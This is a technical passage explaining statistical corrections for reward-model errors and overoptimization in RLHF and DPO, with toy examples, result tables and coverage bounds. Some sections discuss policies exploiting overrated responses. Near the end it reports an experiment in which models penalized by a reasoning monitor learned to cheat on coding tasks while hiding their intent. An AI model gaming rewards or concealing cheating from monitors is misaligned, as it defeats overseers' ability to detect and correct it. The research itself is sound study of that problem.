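Xu and colleagues tested these results on movie reviews. A fine-tuned model completed reviews from their first five words, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true preference probabilities from which they sampled labels. They then trained a new policy with DPO and estimated how often its reviews would beat the fine-tuned model's. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong preference model, and the language model before fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy.

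The table shows the root mean squared error with a 7-billion-parameter model, converted from their mean squared errors.

| Models used in the estimate | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

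One correct model clearly helps, and with a correct preference model the error keeps falling as pairs are added. With a correct reference policy and a random preference model, the error levels off at about 13 percentage points, although in theory it should shrink to zero. Xu and colleagues don't explain this. One possible cause is that they clipped the weights at 100. When the preference model is random, only the weights can correct its errors, and clipping biases them. If so, the result doesn't contradict the theory, because the estimator they ran is no longer fully doubly robust.

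### Training on the estimate

Evaluating a policy chosen in advance is easier than searching for the policy with the highest estimate, because a search favors policies whose estimates are too high by chance. Policy training similarly favors responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose we collect numerical labels for 100 responses from the data policy in the A/B/C example, then choose the policy with the highest doubly robust estimate, with no KL penalty. If $k$ of the responses are type C, the estimate for a policy that always writes C is $1.0 - 0.8k$. Over many such samples, this estimate averages 0.2, the true value. But 37% of samples contain no C, and in those the estimate is 1.0, so the search chooses that policy. In all other samples, the search correctly chooses B.

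The chosen policy has an average estimate of 0.75 and an average true reward of 0.45. So the estimator overstates the chosen policy's reward by 0.29 on average, even though it is unbiased for every fixed policy. The data policy's true reward is 0.476, so this search would make the policy worse on average. Searching with the direct method would do more harm, because it would always choose C, which has a true reward of 0.2. With 1,000 labels, the doubly robust search would choose C only about 3% of the time.

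Xu and colleagues allow for this selection in their analysis of DRPO, which maximizes the estimated win probability minus a KL penalty. Their proof bounds the largest error over all the policies that training could choose. Compared with the best of those policies, the trained policy's win probability is lower by at most

$$O\Big(\beta + \sqrt{\tfrac{v}{n}} + \tfrac{v}{n} + \|\hat\mu/\mu-1\|\,\|\hat g-g^*\|\Big),$$

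where $v$ measures the complexity of the set of policies. If Bradley-Terry preferences hold, a similar bound applies to the true reward. The corresponding bound for PPO contains the reward model's whole error in place of the product, and the one for DPO contains the whole error in the reference policy. These are upper bounds, and for a set as complex as all the policies a large network can represent, $v/n$ may be too large for them to be informative.

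#### Clipping in practice

Xu and colleagues clip every weight to between 0.04 and 2.5 during training. In the A/B/C example with numerical labels, this would reduce C's weight from 53.7 to 2.5 and shrink the correction from −0.429 to −0.020, leaving an estimate of 0.779. Clipping would therefore remove 95% of the correction where the reward model is wrong.

The clipped term can still be useful in training, even if it estimates the win probability inaccurately, because it pushes the policy toward the labeled preferences. It raises the probability of a response that labelers chose more often than the preference model predicted and lowers the probability of one they rejected.

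DRPO isn't an offline method either, because its direct part needs two or three new responses from the current policy for each prompt at every update, though it needs no new labels.

#### Results

Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR summaries. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model did substantially better than PPO and DPO. It also beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. The researchers attribute part of this advantage to the reference policy. DPO depends heavily on having the right reference policy, and they used a public model fine-tuned on a filtered part of the data rather than the model that wrote the labeled summaries.

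On HH-RLHF dialogues with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same version won 57% of comparisons against PPO and did about as well as DPO. A version whose preference model doesn't assume Bradley-Terry did best. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of more general instructions, DRPO performed about as well as DPO variants designed for noisy labels.

The comparison with PPO uses the same reward model for both methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because DRPO also maximizes a probability of winning instead of a score. A response that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points can add at most 1 to that probability, whereas it could dominate PPO's average score. PPO collapsed into repeating high-scoring tokens when its reward model had trained for too long, so the researchers chose an earlier version of the reward model for PPO. Training DRPO without the correction term would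 show how much of the gain comes from double robustness.

### Ratings from a randomized experiment

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) presents an earlier method that learns from individual ratings instead of comparisons. It addresses the problem that people choose what they read, and their reasons for choosing can also affect their ratings. Collecting more ratings can't solve this. If the people who read and rate hateful posts are those who enjoy them, a reward model may learn that hateful posts are good.

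Crowdsourced studies avoid this by assigning texts to readers at random. Lin and colleagues weight each reader's rating by the language model's probability of producing the text, divided by the study's probability of showing it. Their doubly robust version adds an outcome model, which predicts ratings and serves as the reward model. The outcome model can learn from much larger, non-random datasets because the randomized ratings correct its bias. The study's designers know the probability of showing each text, so in theory the estimate is unbiased even if the outcome model is wrong.

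The guarantee is weaker in practice. If a study shows texts from a fixed collection, a language model will give nearly all its probability to texts outside that collection, and the weights provide no information about those texts. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues replaced the study's probabilities with those of a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the study's texts. This spreads probability over similar texts, but the new probabilities are estimates.

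Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two datasets and had GPT-4 compare the results on 2,000 prompts for each. For reducing hate speech, the doubly robust method did significantly better than training on the outcome model alone. For writing persuasive texts about the Hong Kong protests, the purely weighted method beat the doubly robust one. The outcome there was a noisy rating from 0 to 100 that was hard to predict, and they suggest that the outcome model may have added noise. This fits the variance result, since correcting a poor prediction can give a noisier estimate than using no prediction.

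In another test, the researchers reversed every rating in the outcome model's training data. Training on the outcome model alone then produced significantly worse texts. The doubly robust method did slightly better than before, which the researchers don't explain. This is the clearest test of the correction during training, but it used only 600 comparisons, and the judge's agreement with people was low, as was people's agreement with one another.

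### Labels on the policy's own responses

The weights are needed only because one policy wrote the labeled responses and another is being evaluated. If the new policy writes responses and people label a random sample of them, then $\mu = \pi$ and every weight is 1. With scores for $N$ responses and labels for $m$ others, the doubly robust estimate becomes

$$\hat V = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r(x_j,y_j) + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

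This is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. The reward model or AI judge scores every response, and the developer uses the labeled ones to estimate its average error. The missing data are now labels rather than responses. Because the developer decides which responses to label, the probability of labeling each one is known exactly, so a poor reward model can't bias the estimate.

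In the A/B/C example, 100 labels on the trained policy's own responses give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.040, assuming unlimited scores. With 100 old labels and correct weights, the standard deviation was 0.43. Matching the precision of the new labels would take about 115 times as many old ones.

#### When the scores help

Even without weights, a bad reward model adds noise. In this example, simply averaging the 100 new labels and ignoring the scores would give a standard deviation of 0.019, half as large. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the scores by a number $\lambda$:

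$$\hat V_\lambda = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m r_i + \lambda\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \hat r(x_j,y_j) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat r(x_i,y_i)\Big).$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the labels, and $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI. The best $\lambda$ here is −0.74, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.009. This $\lambda$ is negative because the trained policy is so overoptimized that responses with higher scores tend to be worse.

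*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variances for labels that are either 0 or 1. Suppose a policy truly wins half its comparisons. An AI judge records a win in 90% of the comparisons that people score as wins and in 30% of the others, so it reports a win rate of 60%. With 10,000 judge verdicts and 500 human labels, PPI is unbiased and about as precise as 620 human labels alone. With the best $\lambda$, it is about as precise as 780 human labels.

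How well the judge predicts human labels limits the gain. If its verdicts explain a share $R^2$ of the variance in those labels, $m$ human labels combined with unlimited verdicts are at most as precise as $m/(1-R^2)$ human labels alone. The judge in this example has an $R^2$ of 0.375, so 500 labels can be made as precise as 800 at most. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example with an $R^2$ of 0.70, where 2,000 AI ratings and 65 human ones are enough. By the variance formula, together they are about as precise as 200 human ratings.

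An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, uses the labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, then uses those rates to correct the reported win rate. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower variance than this estimator in large samples. However, PPI needs the labeled responses to be a random sample of those being evaluated, as does the calibration curve in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. When wins made up 30% of the labeled sample but 51% of the test set, the curve's estimates were too low by 0.14. The Rogan-Gladen estimates stayed within 0.01 because the judge's error rates were the same in both sets.

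#### Old labels, new responses

Developers can also generate new responses and score them with a judge calibrated on labels for an older policy. *Causal Judge Evaluation* compared this approach with weighting on about 5,000 user prompts and five policies. GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the labels in place of people.

| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Calibrated judge, new responses | 94.4% |
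| Doubly robust, with stabilized weights | 94.1% |
| Importance sampling, with stabilized weights | 47% |
| Importance sampling, with ordinary weights | 38% |

Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80% for the policies that differed from the original policy. Importance sampling still ranked them no better than chance, because the original policy rarely wrote responses like theirs. The doubly robust estimate did well because it included new responses and a calibrated judge, and the weighted correction gave it no advantage.

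Using new responses from each policy removes the need for weights, but labels on old responses can't be used to detect a kind of error that occurs only in the new ones. One of the five policies was designed to write confusing, unhelpful answers, and the calibrated judge overrated them by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This error was detected with a small set of labels on that policy's own answers. The paper recommends 50 to 200 such labels per policy. Adding the average error measured on these labels to the estimate would correct its bias, as in PPI, but the paper prefers to refit the calibration curve or report no value.

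*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends these corrections to ranked lists, such as search results. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses doubly robust estimation with AI judges that imitate people from different demographic groups, so that results can hold beyond the people who happened to give ratings.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to training with a method that corrects biased AI preferences and estimates preference probabilities without a reward model. Labels on a policy's own responses need no weights while the policy stays fixed, as it does in evaluation, but during training each update makes those responses slightly less representative of what the policy currently produces.

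## Do new labels on the policy's responses remove the error?

New labels correct mistakes that the current policy is already exploiting. In simulations, a few rounds of labeling and retraining greatly reduce overoptimization. Some overoptimization remains because each new policy writes responses that nobody has judged yet. Other methods update the reward model on the policy's responses without labels. These updates can make its scores less extreme or spread them further apart, but they can't reveal which of the new responses people prefer.

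### The loop

Iterated RLHF repeats four steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Ask people, or a stronger model, which response in each pair is better.
3. Retrain the reward model on the new pairs, with or without the old ones.
4. Train the policy against the new reward model, then return to step 1.

In the example with types A, B and C, about 20 of 1,000 pairs from the data policy compare a C with another type, compared with about 500 of 1,000 pairs from the policy trained at $\beta = 0.1$. Training again from the reference policy with C's score corrected gives a true reward of 0.565 instead of 0.369.

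Collecting new labels on a policy's responses is almost as old as RLHF for language models. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, cite a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues for the idea of gathering preferences on an up-to-date policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit the first full iterated approach to Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Anthropic's researchers had too few high-scoring responses in their data, and their reward model was poorly calibrated on such responses. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and DeepSeek's first large language model (2024) also relied on repeated annotation, according to Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*. Collecting human labels in rounds is slow,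 and Lang and colleagues point out that keeping the labels' quality high over a long period takes a lot of work.

### How far should the policy move between rounds?

In theory, frequent relabeling should help a lot. Suppose, as before, that the logarithms of the importance weights are roughly normal, and that the policy moves steadily in one direction. The KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so dividing a move of 10 nats into four equal stages makes each stage only $10/16 = 0.625$ nats. The coverage coefficient then falls from about 22,000 for the single move to 1.9 for each stage.

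Wolf and colleagues tested the loop for four rounds on AlpacaFarm instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled responses to 1,000 prompts in place of people. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned starting model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergences. Most methods gained little after the third round, and slight overoptimization remained in the fourth.

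Restarting the policy from that model in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Averaging the weights of the previous round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement but couldn't recover badly overoptimized runs.

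A fourth type of response, D, shows why the second round's starting point matters. Suppose D makes up one in a million of the data policy's responses and has the same true reward (0.2) and inflated score (1.0) as C. After the first round of training, 1,000 new pairs have about a 10% chance of containing a D, so the labels correct C's score but not D's. If the second round restarts from the reference policy, D's share is 0.01%. If it continues from the first round's policy and uses that policy as the new KL reference, D's share reaches 0.7%. A third such round without new labels would raise it to 29%. If 1,000 new pairs were labeled before that round, they would contain about 14 Ds, enough to begin correcting D's score but not to measure it precisely.

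Continuing also has an advantage, a true reward of 0.582 instead of 0.565 after the second round. That may explain why Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues got good results from a moving KL reference, whereas Wolf and colleagues did not. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tuned their KL penalty. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.0001, so their policies had often overoptimized before the next round began.

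### Which pairs to label, and which to keep

Optimization tends to make a policy's responses more alike, which makes them harder to label. If 73% of people prefer one response to another, about 14 independent labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval to exclude a tie. If 55% do, it takes about 380. A reward model combines evidence from many pairs, so it doesn't need this many labels for each one, but it still learns less about which response is better when the two are close.

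A narrow policy may also produce few of the comparisons that matter most. The policy trained at $\beta = 0.05$ writes C 99% of the time, so only about 26 of 1,000 pairs sampled from it compare a C with something else. If labelers instead compared each of its responses with one from the data policy, about 977 of 1,000 pairs would make that comparison. These mixed pairs can show that the whole policy has gone wrong, but they are less useful for ranking a good policy's responses against one another.

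Discarding old pairs could bring back old mistakes. Once the reward model scores C correctly, the retrained policy writes it only 0.04% of the time, so 1,000 new pairs contain fewer than one C on average. A reward model trained from scratch on those pairs alone might overrate C again.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping the pairs from every round, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, however, the reward model trained on all the pairs had four times as many as one trained only on the newest. When they sampled from all four rounds but kept the total number of pairs fixed, the result was only slightly better than with the newest pairs alone. The amount of data therefore seems to explain most of the advantage, and forgetting seems to have been a minor problem.

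A fourth-round reward model trained on only the newest pairs clearly outperformed the first-round model. Both had labels for 1,000 prompts, so the improvement must come largely from which policy wrote the responses. Averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds, called *ensembling*, gave no significant further gain with the smaller reward models but helped more with the larger ones.

Another way to limit forgetting is to restrict how much the evaluator changes. *ARCO* (2026) trains an evaluator and a policy on the same responses and uses a KL penalty to keep the evaluator close to its initial version.

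### What unlabeled responses can correct

Human labels add new information about what people want. Labels from a stronger model are cheaper, but the reward model also learns the stronger model's mistakes. Several methods use neither kind of label and try to correct the reward model using the policy's unlabeled responses.

#### Agreement as a substitute for labels

Lang and colleagues introduced the baseline that Ackermann and colleagues tested, which labels the most common of ten responses to a prompt as preferred. In the original experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Lang and colleagues used a prompt only if at least half of the responses had the same meaning. They marked the highest-scoring response in that group as preferred to a random response from outside it. They added these pairs to the original 10,000, retrained the reward model, and trained a new policy from the original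 starting point.

On 805 AlpacaFarm instructions, AI judges gave the method a 50.2% win rate against an older OpenAI model, compared with 46.8% for PPO. People gave it 57.4%, compared with 55.1% for PPO. If we treat the two win rates in each comparison as independent, a difference of less than about 5 points could be due to chance. The method also did better than PPO on two smaller benchmarks, but it did worse in Ackermann and colleagues' test.

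The labels were poor. Only 59% agreed with the simulated annotator, compared with 56% when the old reward model labeled random pairs. Preferred responses averaged 510 characters and rejected ones 449, so training on these labels may favor longer responses. The agreement rule also excluded many open-ended prompts, where good answers naturally differ.

Agreement can correct occasional mistakes but not a mistake that the policy makes most of the time. If A, B and C were three different answers, the policy trained at $\beta = 0.1$ would write C at least five times in about 71% of sets of ten responses. In most of those sets, the method would record C as the preferred answer.

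Lang and colleagues' other design creates no labels. It treats two responses to a prompt as two views of the same thing and trains the reward model to represent what they have in common. The win rate rose to 49.1% when AI models judged and 56.5% when people did. It isn't obvious why this training should improve rankings, since a ranking depends on how two responses to the same prompt differ.

#### Spreading the scores apart

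Dou and colleagues found that the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt moved closer together during PPO. Their method, MetaRM, measures the spread of the scores for $k$ responses:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)|\big).$$

At each training step, it makes a trial change to the reward model that increases $J$ on the policy's responses. It then computes the gradient of the ordinary loss $L$ on the old labeled pairs and applies that gradient to the original parameters:

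$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta').$$

Here $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes. The procedure favors ways of fitting the old labels that also separate the new responses. But $J$ depends only on the size of each score difference, so reversing the order of all the scores would leave it unchanged. The reward model therefore still learns which response is better only from the old pairs.

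In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 39%, 62%, 73% and 67% of helpfulness prompts after rounds one to four. On harmlessness, the win rate also peaked in the third round. On summaries, it rose to 78% in the fourth round and fell to 72% in the fifth. Each test used only 100 prompts, so no single decline is conclusive, but the win rate eventually fell on all three tasks with both GPT-4 and human judges.

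Dou and colleagues report that the reward model stayed as accurate as before on held-out pairs from the original dataset. They don't report its accuracy on the policy's responses, so the gains could come from wider score gaps, which speed up policy training, rather than from better rankings.

#### Making new responses look like old ones

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, align the reward model's internal representations, or embeddings, of labeled and unlabeled text. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output, called a critic, that estimates the distance between the two sets of embeddings. The language model learns to reduce this distance while it also learns preferences from the labeled pairs. Wu and Choudhury bound the error on the new text by

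$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1,$$

where $\epsilon_S$ is the error on the labeled text and $K$ limits how quickly the score can change. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one set of points has to move to match the other.

They tested DIAL with Gemma-2B. The last column shows a reward model trained with labels from the new domain.

| Change of domain | Old labels only | DIAL | New labels |
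|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Clean to noisy text | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten examples to a full safety dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL worked as well as new labels for translations, but it recovered little of the gap for long essays, where two simpler methods reached about the same rank correlation as DIAL.

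None of these shifts came from policy training, which can change the features that determine quality. Translation changes how a response looks but mostly preserves which of two responses is better. Matching embeddings helps only if good new responses end up near good old ones, and unlabeled text can't guarantee this. If good new responses landed near bad old ones, and bad new ones near good old ones, the two sets of embeddings could match perfectly while the reward model ranked every new pair wrong.

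Even so, matching might limit the damage from exaggerated scores. If it made C look like a mixture of A and B, C's score would fall from 1.0 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and training at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise C's share to at most about 2%, instead of 54%. The reward model still wouldn't rank C as the worst type, and it would underrate a new kind of response that was better than anything in the old data.

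### Evaluators that change during training

Many systems from 2026 replace the single learned score with a *rubric*, a list of written criteria that an AI judge applies to each response. Changing a criterion is quicker than collecting thousands of labels, so the evaluator can change many times during one training run.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) revises the criteria, how the judge scores them, and the formula that combines the scores. Every five training steps, an AI agent checks recent responses and their scores for a failure and proposes several changes. The system rescores the same responses with each proposal and adopts a change only if it repairs the failure without disturbing scores that were already useful.

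Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and averaged the verdicts of three other AI judges.

| Evaluator during training | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final version, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

On writing tasks, known reward-hacking patterns appeared in 7.7% of the untrained policy's outputs, 13.8% after training with the fixed rubric and 6.5% after EvoRS. The fourth row of the table is the most informative because it shows that an evaluator designed for the late policy was much less useful when the researchers used it throughout training. This suggests that the errors that need correcting change as the policy changes.

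*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) uses tasks whose outcomes a program can check. Its reward model judges each step of an attempt three times, giving a verdict $S_j$ of 1 or −1 each time. The final outcome $O$ is also 1 or −1. A step's reward is $R = O + \bar S$, where $\bar S$ is the average verdict. The policy trains on $R$, and the reward model receives a reward of $R\,S_j$ for each verdict. When the verdicts are split, the outcome determines the sign of $R$, so the reward model learns to favor verdicts that match the outcome.

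The table shows the policy's accuracy in percent. The last row also adjusts the difficulty of the training tasks.

| What changes besides the policy | Computer tasks | Text games | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4 | 39.0 | 31.3 |
| Nothing | 48.3 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| Reward model | 49.6 | 55.6 | 40.0 |
| Reward model and tasks | 52.1 | 60.2 | 43.2 |

Updating the reward model added between 1.2 and 4.5 points, less than ordinary policy training did. In the text games, it raised the reward model's accuracy on individual steps from 47.0% to 52.4%, as judged by a stronger model.

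Similar responses are hard for these evaluators to tell apart too, because a policy soon learns to meet broad criteria such as clarity. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent, describes an evaluator that reads the policy's responses before writing criteria to distinguish them. If a share $v$ of the responses meets a criterion, the reward for that criterion is $v(1-v)$, which is highest when half of them meet it. Like MetaRM's measure of spread, this reward does not depend on which responses are better, so the researchers also train the evaluator to reproduce known rankings of other responses.

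Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the rankings and 52.7% without the reward for separation. Removing the rankings lowered accuracy surprisingly little, perhaps because a language model already treats meeting most criteria as good. In a second round, an evaluator trained on the current policy's responses improved more than one trained further on the original policy's, and training with it produced a better policy. Tencent has deployed a model trained with this method in WeChat Search, where it answers tens of millions of requests a day. The company reports significant gains in use over the previous model but doesn't publish their size.

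*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) revises the rubric when scores stop distinguishing responses, and leaves groups of near-identical responses out of policy updates.

### When the policy and the evaluator share a mistake

An evaluator that learns from the policy may come to accept the policy's mistakes. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) rewards an evaluator when the policy's research reports reach consistent conclusions. Consistency is useful evidence if errors are random, but the evaluator would also receive the full reward if the policy always reached the same wrong conclusion.

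Verifiable outcomes reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. In RLAnything, training compares the three verdicts on a step with one another. If all three are the same, they receive the same reward, and the reward model learns nothing from that step, even if the verdict is wrong.

Some systems add checks before changing the evaluator. *HarnessRL* (2026) uses separate model calls to propose and accept a change, and tests each main proposal on the current policy first. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a method that updates a reward only when several critics agree on a ranking. That helps unless they all make the same mistake. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) judges a critic by whether its advice raises a separate reward model's score. This adds an outside judgment, but the policy may learn to exploit the separate reward model.

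Training against a better evaluator can also lead a policy to hide its behavior. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a monitor detected cheating on coding tasks by reading the model's reasoning. Once training penalized what the monitor found, models learned to cheat without revealing their intentions. One proposed remedy is to train the evaluator as the policy's opponent, so that it keeps searching for responses it overrates. But without outside labels, the evaluator cannot reliably distinguish an overrated response from a real improvement. The survey cites work in which self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and concludes that training with such rewards still needs human preference data. Tencent's researchers describe refreshing the ranked examples in production so that the evaluator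 can follow changes in what the company wants.

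## Does training offline, without sampling, avoid the error?

DPO trains a policy directly on fixed preference pairs, so no separate reward model has to score the policy's new responses. Its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, but the finished policy answers with its own. A policy can therefore fit every labeled pair and still often write responses that nobody has judged. Some researchers nonetheless conclude that DPO avoids distribution shift. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) contrasts explicit reward models, which suffer from the shift, with DPO's implicit reward, which "remains inherently aligned with the policy throughout optimization".

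### The reward inside a policy

DPO's implicit reward is $s_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO treats the policy in training as optimal for some unknown reward, calculates that reward from the policy's probabilities, and adjusts the probabilities until the reward fits the labels.

Every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, however bad the policy is. Huang and colleagues prove this for DPO and a family of similar methods. As a result, the implicit reward always favors the policy's own responses:

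$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s_\pi] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s_\pi] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) \le 0.$$

A policy and its implicit reward would agree even if the labels were random, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

RLHF assumes that a reward model generalizes to the policy's responses. DPO moves that assumption into the policy, whose own network has to generalize from the labeled responses to all others. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) instead describes DPO as addressing the assumption, which is one of RLHF's two approximations.

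### What the labeled pairs leave undetermined

For one labeled pair, a DPO training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_l)-s_\pi(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

Each offline training step makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The step doesn't depend on how likely the two are relative to other responses.

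In the earlier example with response types A, B and C, a dataset of 100 pairs has about a 14% chance of containing no comparison between C and another type. When that happens, the loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's. B's true reward is 0.2 higher than A's, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the best ratio is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the original one. All three trained policies below have that ratio, so they have the same loss.

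| Policy | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.476 |
| Trained, no C | 17% | 83% | 0% | 0.566 |
| Trained, half C | 9% | 41% | 50% | 0.383 |
| Trained, mostly C | 2% | 8% | 90% | 0.237 |

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt does no harm, as the first section explained, but the equivalent change in DPO can do a lot of harm. Probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the implicit reward of every response in the dataset by the same amount moves probability to responses outside it. Lowering A and B by 0.23 turns the second row of the table into the last one, where both are less likely than before training. Several research groups have observed this pattern with DPO.

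The policy that training produces depends on the network. If each type has a separate logit, the steps raise B's logit, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, and C ends at 0.8%. In a language model, responses share parameters, so steps that raise B's logit can also change C's. If C resembled B so closely in some respects that C's logit rose by 5 while B's rose by 1, C would reach 54%.

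Shared parameters can also help. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and labeled only 50 of them. Both DPO and on-policy training lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data and raised the probability of the best response, which wasn't in the data. So a drop in the probability of preferred responses doesn't by itself mean that training has failed.

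In a second simulation, the responses shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of the unlabeled ones regardless of their quality. That result must depend on details of the training, because the unlabeled responses would lose probability with one logit per response, a uniform starting policy and plain gradient steps.

### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues use this freedom to draw a formal distinction between DPO and RLHF. They assume that the reference policy generated the labeled responses, and they measure coverage by the largest importance weight, $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, instead of the root mean square of the weights.

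*Global coverage* means that this weight stays below some limit $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every possible policy. *Local coverage* requires the weight to stay below a limit $C_{\text{loc}}$ only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. A method can rely on local coverage only if it keeps its policy within that divergence.

#### A nearly perfect fit with an infinite penalty

Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference policy generates only two. Suppose it generates A 60% of the time and B 40%, with true rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 as before. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy generates A 17% of the time and B 83%. If DPO's implicit reward, with its constant fixed, is 0.01 too low for both A and B, the mean squared error on the data is only 0.0001, but the error multiplies the probability of each by $e^{-0.01/0.1} = 0.905$. The remaining 9.5% of the probability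 goes to the third response, which nobody has judged.

The reference policy assigns that response zero probability, so the KL divergence and the penalty in the RLHF objective are both infinite. Song and colleagues conclude that without global coverage, an accurate fit to the data guarantees nothing about DPO's result. They prove the same for IPO (identity preference optimization), a related method with a squared loss.

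The infinity is an idealization, because a language model's softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. If the reference policy gave the third response a probability of $10^{-20}$, the KL divergence would be about 4.4 nats and the penalty 0.44 points. The infinite loss also comes entirely from the penalty. If all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, writing a bad response 9.5% of the time lowers the average true reward by at most 0.095 points. The more serious danger is the one in the table, where the pairwise loss does not constrain C's share at all.

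#### Two bounds

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the implicit or explicit reward on the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

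The second bound requires RLHF's reward model to give scores between $-R'$ and $R'$, and its KL penalty to apply to the policy's own samples. Together, these conditions keep the trained policy within $2R'/\beta$ nats of the reference policy, because beyond that distance the penalty would exceed any possible gain in score. Song and colleagues point out that with unbounded scores, the counterexample would also apply to RLHF. They consider bounded scores realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize them. DPO has no corresponding limit on its implicit reward for responses outside the data.

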